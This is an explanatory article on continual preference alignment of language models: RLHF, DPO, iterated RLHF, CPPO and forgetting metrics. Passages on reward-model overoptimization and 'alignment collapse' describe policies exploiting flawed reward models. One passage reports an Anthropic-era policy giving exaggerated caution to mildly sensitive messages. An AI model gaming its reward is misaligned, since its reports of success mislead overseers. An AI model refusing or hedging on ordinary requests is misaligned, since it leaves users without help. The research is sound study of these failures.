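# Continual preference alignment of language models without a reward model for each task

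## What does it mean to learn preferences continually without a reward model for each task?

Continual preference alignment trains a language model on human preferences that arrive in stages. At each stage, the model should learn what people want from a new task and keep what it learned from earlier ones. The usual way to teach preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on a second network, the reward model, to score each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2023, researchers have also had methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and some have tried to extend them to a sequence of tasks.

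*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark in which an assistant learns three tasks in turn. The first uses about 35,000 examples of questions with better and worse answers, the second about 15,000 Reddit posts with competing summaries, and the third about 25,000 unfinished film reviews, where the preferred completion is the one with positive sentiment. By the end, the assistant should write positive endings to reviews and still answer questions the way people preferred in the first stage, although nothing in the film review data rewards it for answering questions that way.

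A model trained on the tasks in order scores lower than one trained on them together. In the COPR experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained to imitate the best responses for the three tasks in order, and it finished with a score of 0.772 out of 1 on the questions. The same model trained on all three tasks together scored 0.825. Training in order also gave a lower score on the reviews, 0.580 against 0.641, even though the reviews came last and the model had no later training that could make it forget them. Part of the gap must therefore have a cause other than forgetting, perhaps that learning the tasks together makes the model better at them.

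### From rankings to scores

The training data consists of preference rankings, each of which orders two or more responses to the same prompt from least to most preferred. A ranking of two responses is called a preference pair. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labelers to pick the best of four responses instead of grading each one, because labelers found it hard to give consistent fine-grained grades. The choices were still noisy. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 60% of such choices, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

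Noisy choices call for a model of probabilities, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the first response scores one point more than the second, people prefer it about 73% of the time; with a lead of two points the figure is 88%. It makes no difference whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Only the difference counts, and the derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) below depends on exactly this. For rankings of more than two responses there is a generalization, the Plackett-Luce model.

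### What RLHF optimizes

RLHF has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect preference rankings and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is small when the reward model scores $y_w$ well above $y_l$.

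In the third stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because it is in effect a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The third stage maximizes

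$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for straying from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen model that is normally the result of the first stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has strayed. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, averaged over responses that the policy generates.

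The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment and was fitted to a limited range of text. A policy that moves far from this range can get high scores for responses that no person would like. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment, which would end up producing incoherent text. The penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses.

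This objective has an exact solution. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, recall from earlier work, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by the sum of these products so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

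The sum $Z(x)$ runs over every response the model could write, and each one needs a score. In one of the tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote continuations of just 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about $7 \times 10^{112}$ continuations for a single prompt. The formula describes the ideal policy but gives no practical way to compute it, so RLHF approaches that policy by trial and error.

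### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO uses the same formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, Rafailov and colleagues ask which reward a given policy would be best for. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The sum is still in there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley-Terry model looks only at differences, so it cancels. What is left is the probability of a human preference written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference policy. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the ideal one, and asking it to make the observed preferences as likely as possible, yields the DPO loss:

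$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the preference pairs. This is the reward model's loss with a new expression where the score used to be. That expression, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, is the implicit reward. It is positive for a response that the policy now finds more likely than the reference policy does, and negative for one it finds less likely.

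At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that people prefer $y_w$ is 50%. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$, the implicit rewards differ by about 0.14 and the predicted chance rises to only 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of roughly 3.5 billion. Because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, this factor comes to about 1.25 per token when spread over a hundred tokens. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum. However, Rafailov and colleagues weight each pair so that it moves the parameters strongly while the implicit reward has it in the wrong order, and less and less once the order is right.

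DPO removes the separate reward network and the need to generate and score responses during training, but it still assumes that Bradley-Terry scores underlie people's choices. The implicit form of the reward does not narrow the range of preferences that a method can represent, at least in theory. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward function has an equivalent, differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which some policy expresses as its implicit reward. However, an implicit reward has meaning only relative to a particular reference policy. This hardly matters with one dataset, but with a sequence of them, somebody has to decide which model serves as the reference at each stage.

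### A sequence of tasks

In *COPR*, Zhang and colleagues set the problem up as follows. Tasks $T_1, T_2, \dots$ arrive one at a time, each with a preference dataset $D_t$ and a hidden reward function $r_t$. The first policy, $\pi_0$, is the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training on task $t$ starts from $\pi_{t-1}$, the policy that the previous stage produced, and this policy also serves as the reference. The ideal policy for task $t$ is then

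$$\pi_t^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_t(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

and the goal after $t$ tasks is a single policy that lies close to all of $\pi_1^*, \dots, \pi_t^*$, each on the prompts of its own task.

A developer who still had all the old data could simply train on everything again. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as the naive baseline and lists its drawbacks as the computation and storage it requires and the privacy risk to the people who supplied the data. Retraining this way is sometimes impossible, since a developer who adapts an openly released model may not have access to the data behind it. Continual learning in the strict sense therefore assumes that little or none of the old data is available.

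Under this assumption the policy tends to forget, meaning that training on later tasks lowers its performance on earlier ones. This happens because the same parameters serve every task. The KL penalty does not prevent it, because at each stage the penalty ties the new policy to the previous one only on prompts from the current dataset. If that dataset contains film reviews, the policy can stay close to its predecessor on film reviews but drift far from it on questions, and no term in the objective would measure the drift.

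Two remedies from the wider field of continual learning recur in the work on preferences. Experience replay mixes a small stored sample of earlier tasks' data into the training on the new one; for the DPO baseline in *COPR* the sample was 5% of the historical data. More replay protects old tasks better, but the store grows with the number of tasks and the privacy problem comes back with it. Parameter regularization needs no old examples. It adds to the loss a penalty of the form

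$$\sum_i w_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2,$$

which makes it costly to move a parameter $\theta_i$ away from the value it had after the previous task. In the plainest version every weight $w_i$ is the same. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, gives larger weights to the parameters that mattered more for old tasks, as estimated from how sensitive the old model's predictions were to them. Both remedies face the same tension. A model held too firmly to its past learns the new task badly, and one left too free loses the old tasks.

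The problem's difficulty depends on what changes between stages. In task-incremental learning, the kind of task changes, as with the questions, summaries and reviews above. In domain-incremental learning, the task stays the same and the subject matter changes. For example, *CPPO* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to summarize posts from a Reddit forum about relationships and then posts from other forums on books, travel, cooking and so on. Both terms come from classification, where task-incremental strictly means that the stages have disjoint sets of labels, and domain-incremental means that they have the same labels but different inputs. Preference data have no labels of that sort, so researchers use the terms by analogy. The distinction is still useful because good summaries of travel posts and relationship posts meet mostly the same standard, whereas the standard for a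 cheerful ending to a review gives little guidance on how to answer a medical question.

The CPPO paper motivates continual learning with the COVID-19 pandemic, during which government policy and public opinion changed, and argues that an assistant should change with them. In such a case, the newer preference should replace the older one. The goal stated above does not allow this, because it counts every departure from an earlier ideal policy as a loss. The conflict does not arise in the benchmarks because each stage has different prompts, so they measure whether a model can add preferences but not whether it can revise them.

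### Four ways to arrange the reward model

"Without a reward model for each task" can describe several different arrangements, and papers do not always keep them apart.

| Arrangement | What the developer trains when a task arrives | Old preference data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new reward model for each task | A fresh reward model on the new rankings, then the policy | None for the reward model |
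| One reward model, retrained | The reward model and the policy, on old and new data together | All |
| One reward model, carried forward | The existing reward model on the new rankings, then the policy | None or a small sample |
| No reward model | The policy only | None or a small sample |

The simplest extension of RLHF is to fit a new reward model for each task. But the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, so separately fitted reward models have no common zero point, and one can't simply compare or add their scores. The second arrangement is iterated RLHF, the baseline in the comparisons that follow. In similar early work, Ziegler and colleagues refitted their reward model 19 times in some runs, each time on all the labels collected so far, though within a single task.

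*CPPO* uses the third arrangement, although its formal problem statement reads like the first, with a reward model $r_t$ learned on the data of each task $t$. In the experiments, a single reward model is trained on the tasks in sequence, with a form of parameter regularization to protect what it has already learned. It needs this protection because a reward model is also a neural network and can forget just as the policy can.

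Iterated RLHF and CPPO each keep a single reward model, so in that sense they already work without one *for each task*. DPO applied to one task after another keeps no reward model at all. Neither does COPR, which replaces the learned scores with a simple rule based on each response's place in the ranking. These two methods can retain old preferences only in the policy itself or in a small store of old examples.

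### Measuring what a model keeps

The measures come from the literature on classification, and Wang and colleagues give their standard forms. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the score on task $j$ after training on task $k$. Average accuracy is the mean score over all tasks learned so far, and average incremental accuracy is the mean of this figure over all stages:

$$\mathrm{AA}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}, \qquad \mathrm{AIA}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{AA}_i.$$

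Backward transfer is the mean change in earlier tasks' scores since the model learned each of them. The forgetting measure is the mean drop from the best score that each earlier task ever had:

$$\mathrm{BWT}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big(a_{k,j} - a_{j,j}\big), \qquad \mathrm{FM}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\max_{i<k}\big(a_{i,j} - a_{k,j}\big).$$

Both sums stop before the current task, which the model has had no chance to forget, as *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) points out.

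Suppose a policy scores 0.80 on task 1. It then trains on task 2, where it scores 0.70, and its score on task 1 falls to 0.74. Average accuracy is now (0.74 + 0.70)/2 = 0.72. Average incremental accuracy is (0.80 + 0.72)/2 = 0.76, which is higher because it includes the 0.80 from before the drop. Backward transfer is 0.74 − 0.80 = −0.06, and the forgetting measure is 0.06.

With two tasks, forgetting is always the negative of backward transfer. With three or more, the two can differ in size. If task 1's score had risen from 0.80 to 0.83 before falling to 0.74, its backward transfer would still be −0.06, but its forgetting would be 0.09. In *COPR*, for example, a baseline that combines the ranking method RRHF with experience replay has a backward transfer of −0.011 and a forgetting measure of 0.018.

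Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. *A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (2023) points out that two models with similar average accuracy can differ greatly in forgetting, because one learns new tasks well but loses old ones while the other retains old tasks but learns new ones poorly. Low forgetting can also hide poor performance. A policy that reached only 0.60 on task 1 and stayed there has forgotten nothing, but it is still worse at task 1 than the policy in the example, which fell to 0.74.

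Performance is harder to measure in preference learning than in classification, where $a_{k,j}$ is the share of correct answers. There is no correct answer for a summary or a cheerful review, so the COPR benchmark uses a preference metric, a fixed model that scores the policy's responses between 0 and 1 in place of human judges. Each of the benchmark's three tasks has a different metric, such as a small sentiment classifier for the reviews, so even a method that trains without a reward model depends on several for evaluation. Averaging the three scores gives a gain of 0.05 on the sentiment classifier the same weight as a gain of 0.05 on the model that grades answers to questions, though people might not value the two gains equally.

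## How do methods that keep a reward model handle new tasks?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) introduced iterated RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to fix reward models that had stopped being reliable. They were building a chat assistant at the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with the assistant and chose between two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it with PPO.

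### Why a reward model goes out of date

The reward model predicted people's choices well for ordinary replies but less well for very good ones. When Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Good replies are harder to tell apart, and the data contained few of them. A policy produces more good replies as it improves, so the reward model becomes less reliable.

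To see how this affects training, the researchers split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained the policy against one reward model and graded it with the other. The two gave similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores on average, so the policy was making gains that did not carry over to the other reward model. The test may understate the problem, because two reward models fitted to the same kind of data can share errors.

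Researchers call this failure reward-model overoptimization. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the field, describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward can keep rising during training while people's actual preference for the responses levels off and eventually falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided the best-known evidence, using a stronger reward model as the ground truth. The KL penalty limits overoptimization, but a strong penalty also holds back learning. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's weight at only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

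Their own remedy was to collect new comparisons on the latest policy's replies. They trained the best policy they could, let crowdworkers talk to it, and mixed the new comparisons with all the earlier ones. They then trained new reward models on the mixture and new policies against those, rather than continuing to train the old models. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, in addition to about 140,000 earlier ones. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which would have narrowed the new data, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

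The new comparisons were harder to predict, as the final reward model matched people's preferences on 74% of test pairs from the original assistant but only 67% of those from the latest policies. To test whether the new data helped only because there was more of it, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the original assistant, and the other used an even mixture of early, intermediate and recent ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so replies from newer policies improved the reward model more than the same number of old ones.

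### One name for two procedures

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines iterative online RLHF as repeated rounds of fitting a reward model, updating the policy against it and then sampling new pairs of responses from that policy. The prompts come from the same distribution throughout, so no round introduces a new task.

The name has a different meaning in continual learning. In *CPPO*, Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's practice of periodically retraining on new and historical data, and they base their baseline only on that practice. When a second task arrives, they fit a reward model to the rankings from both tasks and train the policy on the prompts from both. The rankings come from an existing dataset, so none compare responses from the latest policy.

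"Repeated rounds" here means repeatedly collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses for one kind of preference. "Pooled retraining" means training on old and new data together when the task changes. Anthropic's procedure combined elements of both, since the team added each week's comparisons to the existing ones, and this may be why people came to use one name for both.

Repeated rounds and pooled retraining address different problems. Repeated rounds correct the reward model on the kind of response the policy has learned to write. Pooled retraining keeps the old task in the training data so that neither the reward model nor the policy forgets it. A developer who only pools existing datasets may therefore prevent forgetting but still have a reward model that the policy can exploit.

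### What repeated rounds achieve

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, using a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they could measure how far the reward models used in training, which had only 70 or 160 million parameters, departed from those preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of answers, a new small reward model learned from the labels, and PPO trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

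They varied three decisions:

- The reward model can learn from all comparisons so far, from the latest round's alone, or from a sample of constant size drawn from all rounds.
- The policy can train against the latest reward model, against the average or the minimum of the scores from every reward model so far, or against one model whose weights are the average of theirs.
- The policy can start each round from the supervised model, from the previous round's result, or from a weighted average of where the previous round began and ended.

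Pooling all the comparisons worked best, and sampling from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest round. Pooling's advantage was clearest when the policy had moved a moderate distance from the supervised model, at a KL divergence of about 50 to 200. Beyond 200, the first-round policy's gold scores fell sharply below zero, while fourth-round policies' scores stayed positive under all three ways of handling the data. Pooling probably worked best because it used more training data, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found reduces overoptimization.

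The drawback is that the compute needed to train the reward model grows linearly with the number of rounds. In this experiment, the first reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons and the fourth on 4,000. The four reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons in total, compared with 4,000 if each had used only its own round's data. After ten rounds, the totals would be 55,000 and 10,000.

Wolf and colleagues hoped to avoid this by combining the reward models instead of the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters, taking the average or the minimum of the scores did nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data, but the developer has to run every reward model throughout policy training.

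Results also depended on which model the policy started from in each round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable choice, although it discards what the policy had learned. Policies that continued from an overoptimized predecessor did not recover, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from the weighted average gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with restarting from the supervised model within four rounds, and the worst runs did not recover.

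Even in the best configuration, gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The small reward models' scores came to match the gold model's more closely on average, but in every round they still diverged once the policy had moved far enough from the supervised model.

More rounds may even make things worse. The policy generates the examples from which the next reward model learns, but ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed and ignores this influence. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove that the full gradient of the policy's objective contains a second term that accounts for this influence. They argue that omitting the term can lead to "alignment collapse", in which the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those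 responses strengthens the error. In their small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. They also report that a penalty based on the missing term gave better results than standard repeated rounds for a language model with 1 billion parameters.

The smallest reward models of Wolf and colleagues were a hundredth of the size of the gold model, but they still improved from round to round. This may be because each policy restarted from the supervised model, which weakens the feedback loop between policy and reward model. The loop is tighter when each policy continues from the last, and those were the runs that got stuck.

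### What carries over when the task changes

In the simulation, the gold model never changes, so old and new comparisons express the same preferences. Old comparisons are then simply more data, and a reward model trained only on the latest round still learns the right preferences. This is no longer true with a new task. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness or mainly to judge harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other quality, while a reward model trained on a mixture could judge both. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not reduce accuracy on either the summaries or the conversations. The case for keeping old data is therefore stronger when tasks change than the simulation suggests. But the models trained on mixtures received all kinds of comparison together, so the results show that one model can hold several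 kinds of preference, but not whether it can acquire them one after another.

Even with a good pooled reward model, the policy can still favor one task too heavily. At an earlier stage of the Anthropic project, many policies answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated caution, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and they partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Anyone who pools several tasks must also choose what share of the prompts comes from each task.

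Starting each task from the previous policy did worst in the simulation, and both CPPO and DPO applied in sequence start this way. The damage in the simulation was probably unusually large, because a KL weight of 0.0001 left the early policies almost free to exploit their reward models. CPPO's summarization experiment began with a weight of 0.1, although the two weights are hard to compare exactly when the rewards have different scales. Still, a policy that learns bad behavior from a flawed reward on one task should carry it into the next.

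Repeated rounds help mainly by adding new comparisons where the reward model is weakest, which a benchmark with fixed rankings does not allow. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a partial substitute. It refits the reward model to the existing comparisons, giving more weight to those that better represent what the current policy writes. This requires no new labels, but it reuses the old comparisons, which strict continual learning assumes are no longer available.

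### Carrying one reward model forward

CPPO (continual proximal policy optimization) is built for this stricter case. It trains a single reward model on one task after another and limits forgetting with Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a 2018 parameter regularization method. MAS penalizes changes to each parameter according to how sensitive the network's output is to small changes in it, which can be estimated from inputs without labels. Parameters with little effect on the output can therefore move almost freely, while influential ones stay close to their earlier values.

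Zhang and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. After training on the first task, the relationship posts, the reward model scored the summary people preferred higher in 74.4% of test pairs. After training on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell to 72.0% with MAS and 69.7% without it. Since random guessing would give 50%, the reward model lost about a tenth of its advantage over chance with MAS and about a fifth without it. MAS barely reduced accuracy on the new task, which was 74.8% with MAS and 75.0% without it.

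*HPSv3++* (2026) applies the same approach to images, adapting a reward model to the output of newer image generators. It limits forgetting with orthogonal gradient descent, which removes the part of each update that would change what the model computes for old data. The problem is still largely unsolved. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, treats continual learning as a direction for future work and lists reward models that can adapt over time as one of the requirements.

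### How CPPO trains the policy

A reward model that remembers the first task does not by itself stop the policy from forgetting it. CPPO therefore adds a retention penalty to ordinary PPO and gives every response two weights, one for learning and one for retention. In slightly simplified notation, it maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_{\text{learn}}(x,y)\,L_{\text{PPO}} - w_{\text{keep}}(x,y)\,L_{\text{keep}} - c\,L_{\text{value}}\,\big].$$

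The first term is the usual PPO objective. It raises the probability of responses that did better than expected, with a cap on how much a single update can gain by changing that probability. The last term trains the auxiliary network that supplies the expectation. The middle term is the retention penalty, which for each token $y_i$ of the response is

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big)^2,$$

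where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The penalty grows when the new policy assigns the response a probability different from the one that the old policy assigned.

A full KL divergence would compare the two policies on every token in the vocabulary at each position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a batch of 512 summaries of 50 tokens each would require storing 1.28 billion probabilities. The squared difference needs only the 25,600 probabilities of the tokens in the summaries.

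CPPO chooses the weights based on how probable each response is under the policy and how much reward it received. A value counts as high if it is more than 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and as low if it is more than 0.85 below. These thresholds sort the responses, called "rollouts" in reinforcement learning, into five types.

| Rollout type | Probability | Reward | Learning weight | Retention weight |
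|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | At least one of the two is near the average | | 1 | 1 |

CPPO strengthens both learning and retention for high-performance responses, which the policy should keep writing. The policy should become less likely to write overfitting responses, which are likely but have poor rewards, and more likely to write high-variance responses, which are rare but have good rewards. A penalty for departing from old behavior would hinder both changes. CPPO gives less weight to noisy responses, which are rare and have poor rewards, because learning from them may lead to overoptimization.

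Most responses are probably normal. If probability and reward were independent and followed bell curves, only about 16% of responses would belong to the other four types. For the rest, CPPO would amount to PPO with a plain retention penalty.

There are two ways to set the exact weights. The heuristic version raises or lowers the weights in proportion to the distance from the average, keeping them between 0.5 and 2.5. For instance, a high-performance response whose reward is 1.7 standard deviations above the average gets a retention weight of 2. The learned version uses gradient descent to fit both weights for every response in a batch, so that they follow the pattern in the table and stay close to 1, and then discards them. For a small policy, this took about 8 seconds per batch, compared with about 400 seconds to generate the responses.

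In theory, the policy should preserve its behavior on high-reward responses to the old task's prompts. The published CPPO algorithm has no old prompts, so it computes the retention penalty on responses to the new ones. It therefore has the same weakness as the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF. The new prompts are a reasonable substitute when both tasks involve summarizing Reddit posts, but they would be a much worse one if the tasks were of different kinds.

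### The summarization experiment

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as the policy and a larger version with 1.3 billion parameters as the reward model. They trained the reward model on about 52,000 human comparisons for the relationship forum and about 40,000 for the other forums, which cover 28 subjects. To grade the policies, they trained a separate preference metric with 6.7 billion parameters on the comparisons from both tasks. Its scores matched human preferences on about 76% of test pairs. The scores have no fixed range, but for reference, human-written summaries averaged 2.903 and ChatGPT's averaged 3.242.

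| Method | Task 1, after task 1 | Change on task 1 after task 2 | Task 2 | Final score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in order, reward model without MAS | 2.629 | −0.144 | 2.546 | 2.502 |
| PPO in order, reward model with MAS | 2.629 | −0.080 | 2.687 | 2.612 |
| Iterated RLHF (pooled retraining with PPO) | 2.629 | −0.061 | 2.732 | 2.666 |
| CPPO with learned weights | 3.180 | +0.161 | 3.085 | 3.207 |

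The three PPO methods share their result on the first task because they differ only in what they do when the second task arrives. They provide the experiment's best evidence on how much performance is lost by carrying a reward model forward. Compared with pooled retraining, an unprotected reward model lowered the final score by 0.164, and MAS recovered about two thirds of that. The methods rank as expected, but the scores of individual runs varied by 0.12 to 0.24, so the experiment cannot establish differences of this size. It does suggest that, with two similar tasks and a protected reward model, giving up the old data lowers the score only slightly.

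CPPO performs far better than all three. Zhang and colleagues present this as a better balance between learning and retention. CPPO's final score of 3.207, against 2.666 for iterated RLHF, suggests that it preserves preferences better than retraining on everything does.

### Where CPPO's lead comes from

The scores from the first task do not support that reading. CPPO was already 0.55 ahead when it had learned only to summarize relationship posts and had no earlier preferences to forget, and it was 0.54 ahead at the end. The gap in the final scores is therefore little evidence of better retention. CPPO's advantage seems to come mostly from training this small policy better on any single task.

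The likely reason is more stable training. In the PPO runs, the policy's divergence from its reference and the auxiliary network's errors tended to jump suddenly, after which the reward stopped improving. A retention penalty can prevent this, even during the first task, by keeping the policy close to the supervised model. Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation. Eight other continual-learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation, all beat plain PPO on the first task. They also all finished above iterated RLHF, with final scores between 2.700 and 2.846, although iterated RLHF had access to the old data and they did not. If that access had decided the outcome, iterated RLHF should have beaten at least some of them.

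Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of CPPO one at a time, again measuring the effect on the first task, before training on a second. The score fell from 3.180 to 2.837 when they fixed all learning weights at 1, and to 2.476 when they fixed all retention weights at 1. Without any retention penalty it fell to 2.012, well below plain PPO's 2.629. Uneven learning weights thus help only when combined with the penalty, and lower the score without it.

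*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of reward. It trains models on a sequence of reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check. Forgetting is modest, and on average, training on later tasks improves performance on earlier ones. The remaining gap between sequential training and training on all tasks together comes from how well the models learn each new task and how much earlier training helps them learn it.

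The change in score on the first task is the better evidence on retention. CPPO's score on relationship posts rose by 0.161 after it had trained on the other forums, while iterated RLHF's score fell by 0.061. This favors CPPO but is hard to interpret. Both tasks are summarization, so CPPO may have improved on the old posts because it had more training in summarization. The drop for iterated RLHF is hardly forgetting in the usual sense, because the relationship posts were still in its training data. That drop is also smaller than the 0.183 by which PPO's scores on the first task varied between runs.

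The preference metric is another reason for caution. It rated CPPO's summaries above those written by people, but human raters disagreed. In a separate test on 100 posts, with a larger GPT-2 policy, they gave an average of 4.90 to human summaries, 4.76 to ChatGPT's, 4.73 to CPPO's and 4.37 to PPO's. This confirms that CPPO improves on PPO, but the raters did not see any summaries from iterated RLHF. CPPO also does not remove the risk of overoptimization. When Zhang and colleagues extended training to 100,000 steps, about four times the normal length, the reward model's scores came to far exceed the preference metric's. They warn that both PPO and CPPO can get high rewards for poor summaries.

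Iterated RLHF forgot almost nothing in a second experiment with larger models. The researchers used a policy and a reward model with 7 billion parameters each and split 18 Reddit forums into three successive tasks, chosen so that a reward model trained on one would do poorly on the others. Backward transfer was −0.0004 for iterated RLHF and −0.013 for CPPO. CPPO still had the higher average accuracy, 0.890 against 0.879, but this lead was about a quarter of the variation between runs, compared with more than four times the variation in the summarization experiment. The researchers note that training was much more stable with the larger models, which leaves less instability for CPPO to reduce. They did not combine CPPO's weights with pooled data, so it is unknown how much the old data would add once policy training is stable.

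## What happens when DPO is trained on one task after another?

The simplest way to learn preferences in stages without a reward model is to run DPO on the first dataset, then continue training the resulting model with DPO on the second. This requires no stored examples from the first dataset and no extra penalties. How much the model forgets is the baseline for more elaborate methods.

### The reference moves with the policy

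In sequential DPO, the reference policy is usually the model from the previous stage. *sDPO* (2024), an early example, splits the preference data into parts, ideally ordered from easy to hard, and at each step uses the previous step's model as both starting point and reference. If $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first stage, the second stage minimizes the DPO loss over the second dataset's preference pairs, with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This resets the implicit rewards to zero, whatever the model learned before. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) recommends this reset because a distant, fixed reference can constrain the policy too strongly. However, after the reset, no later stage penalizes the distance the policy has already moved from the original model.

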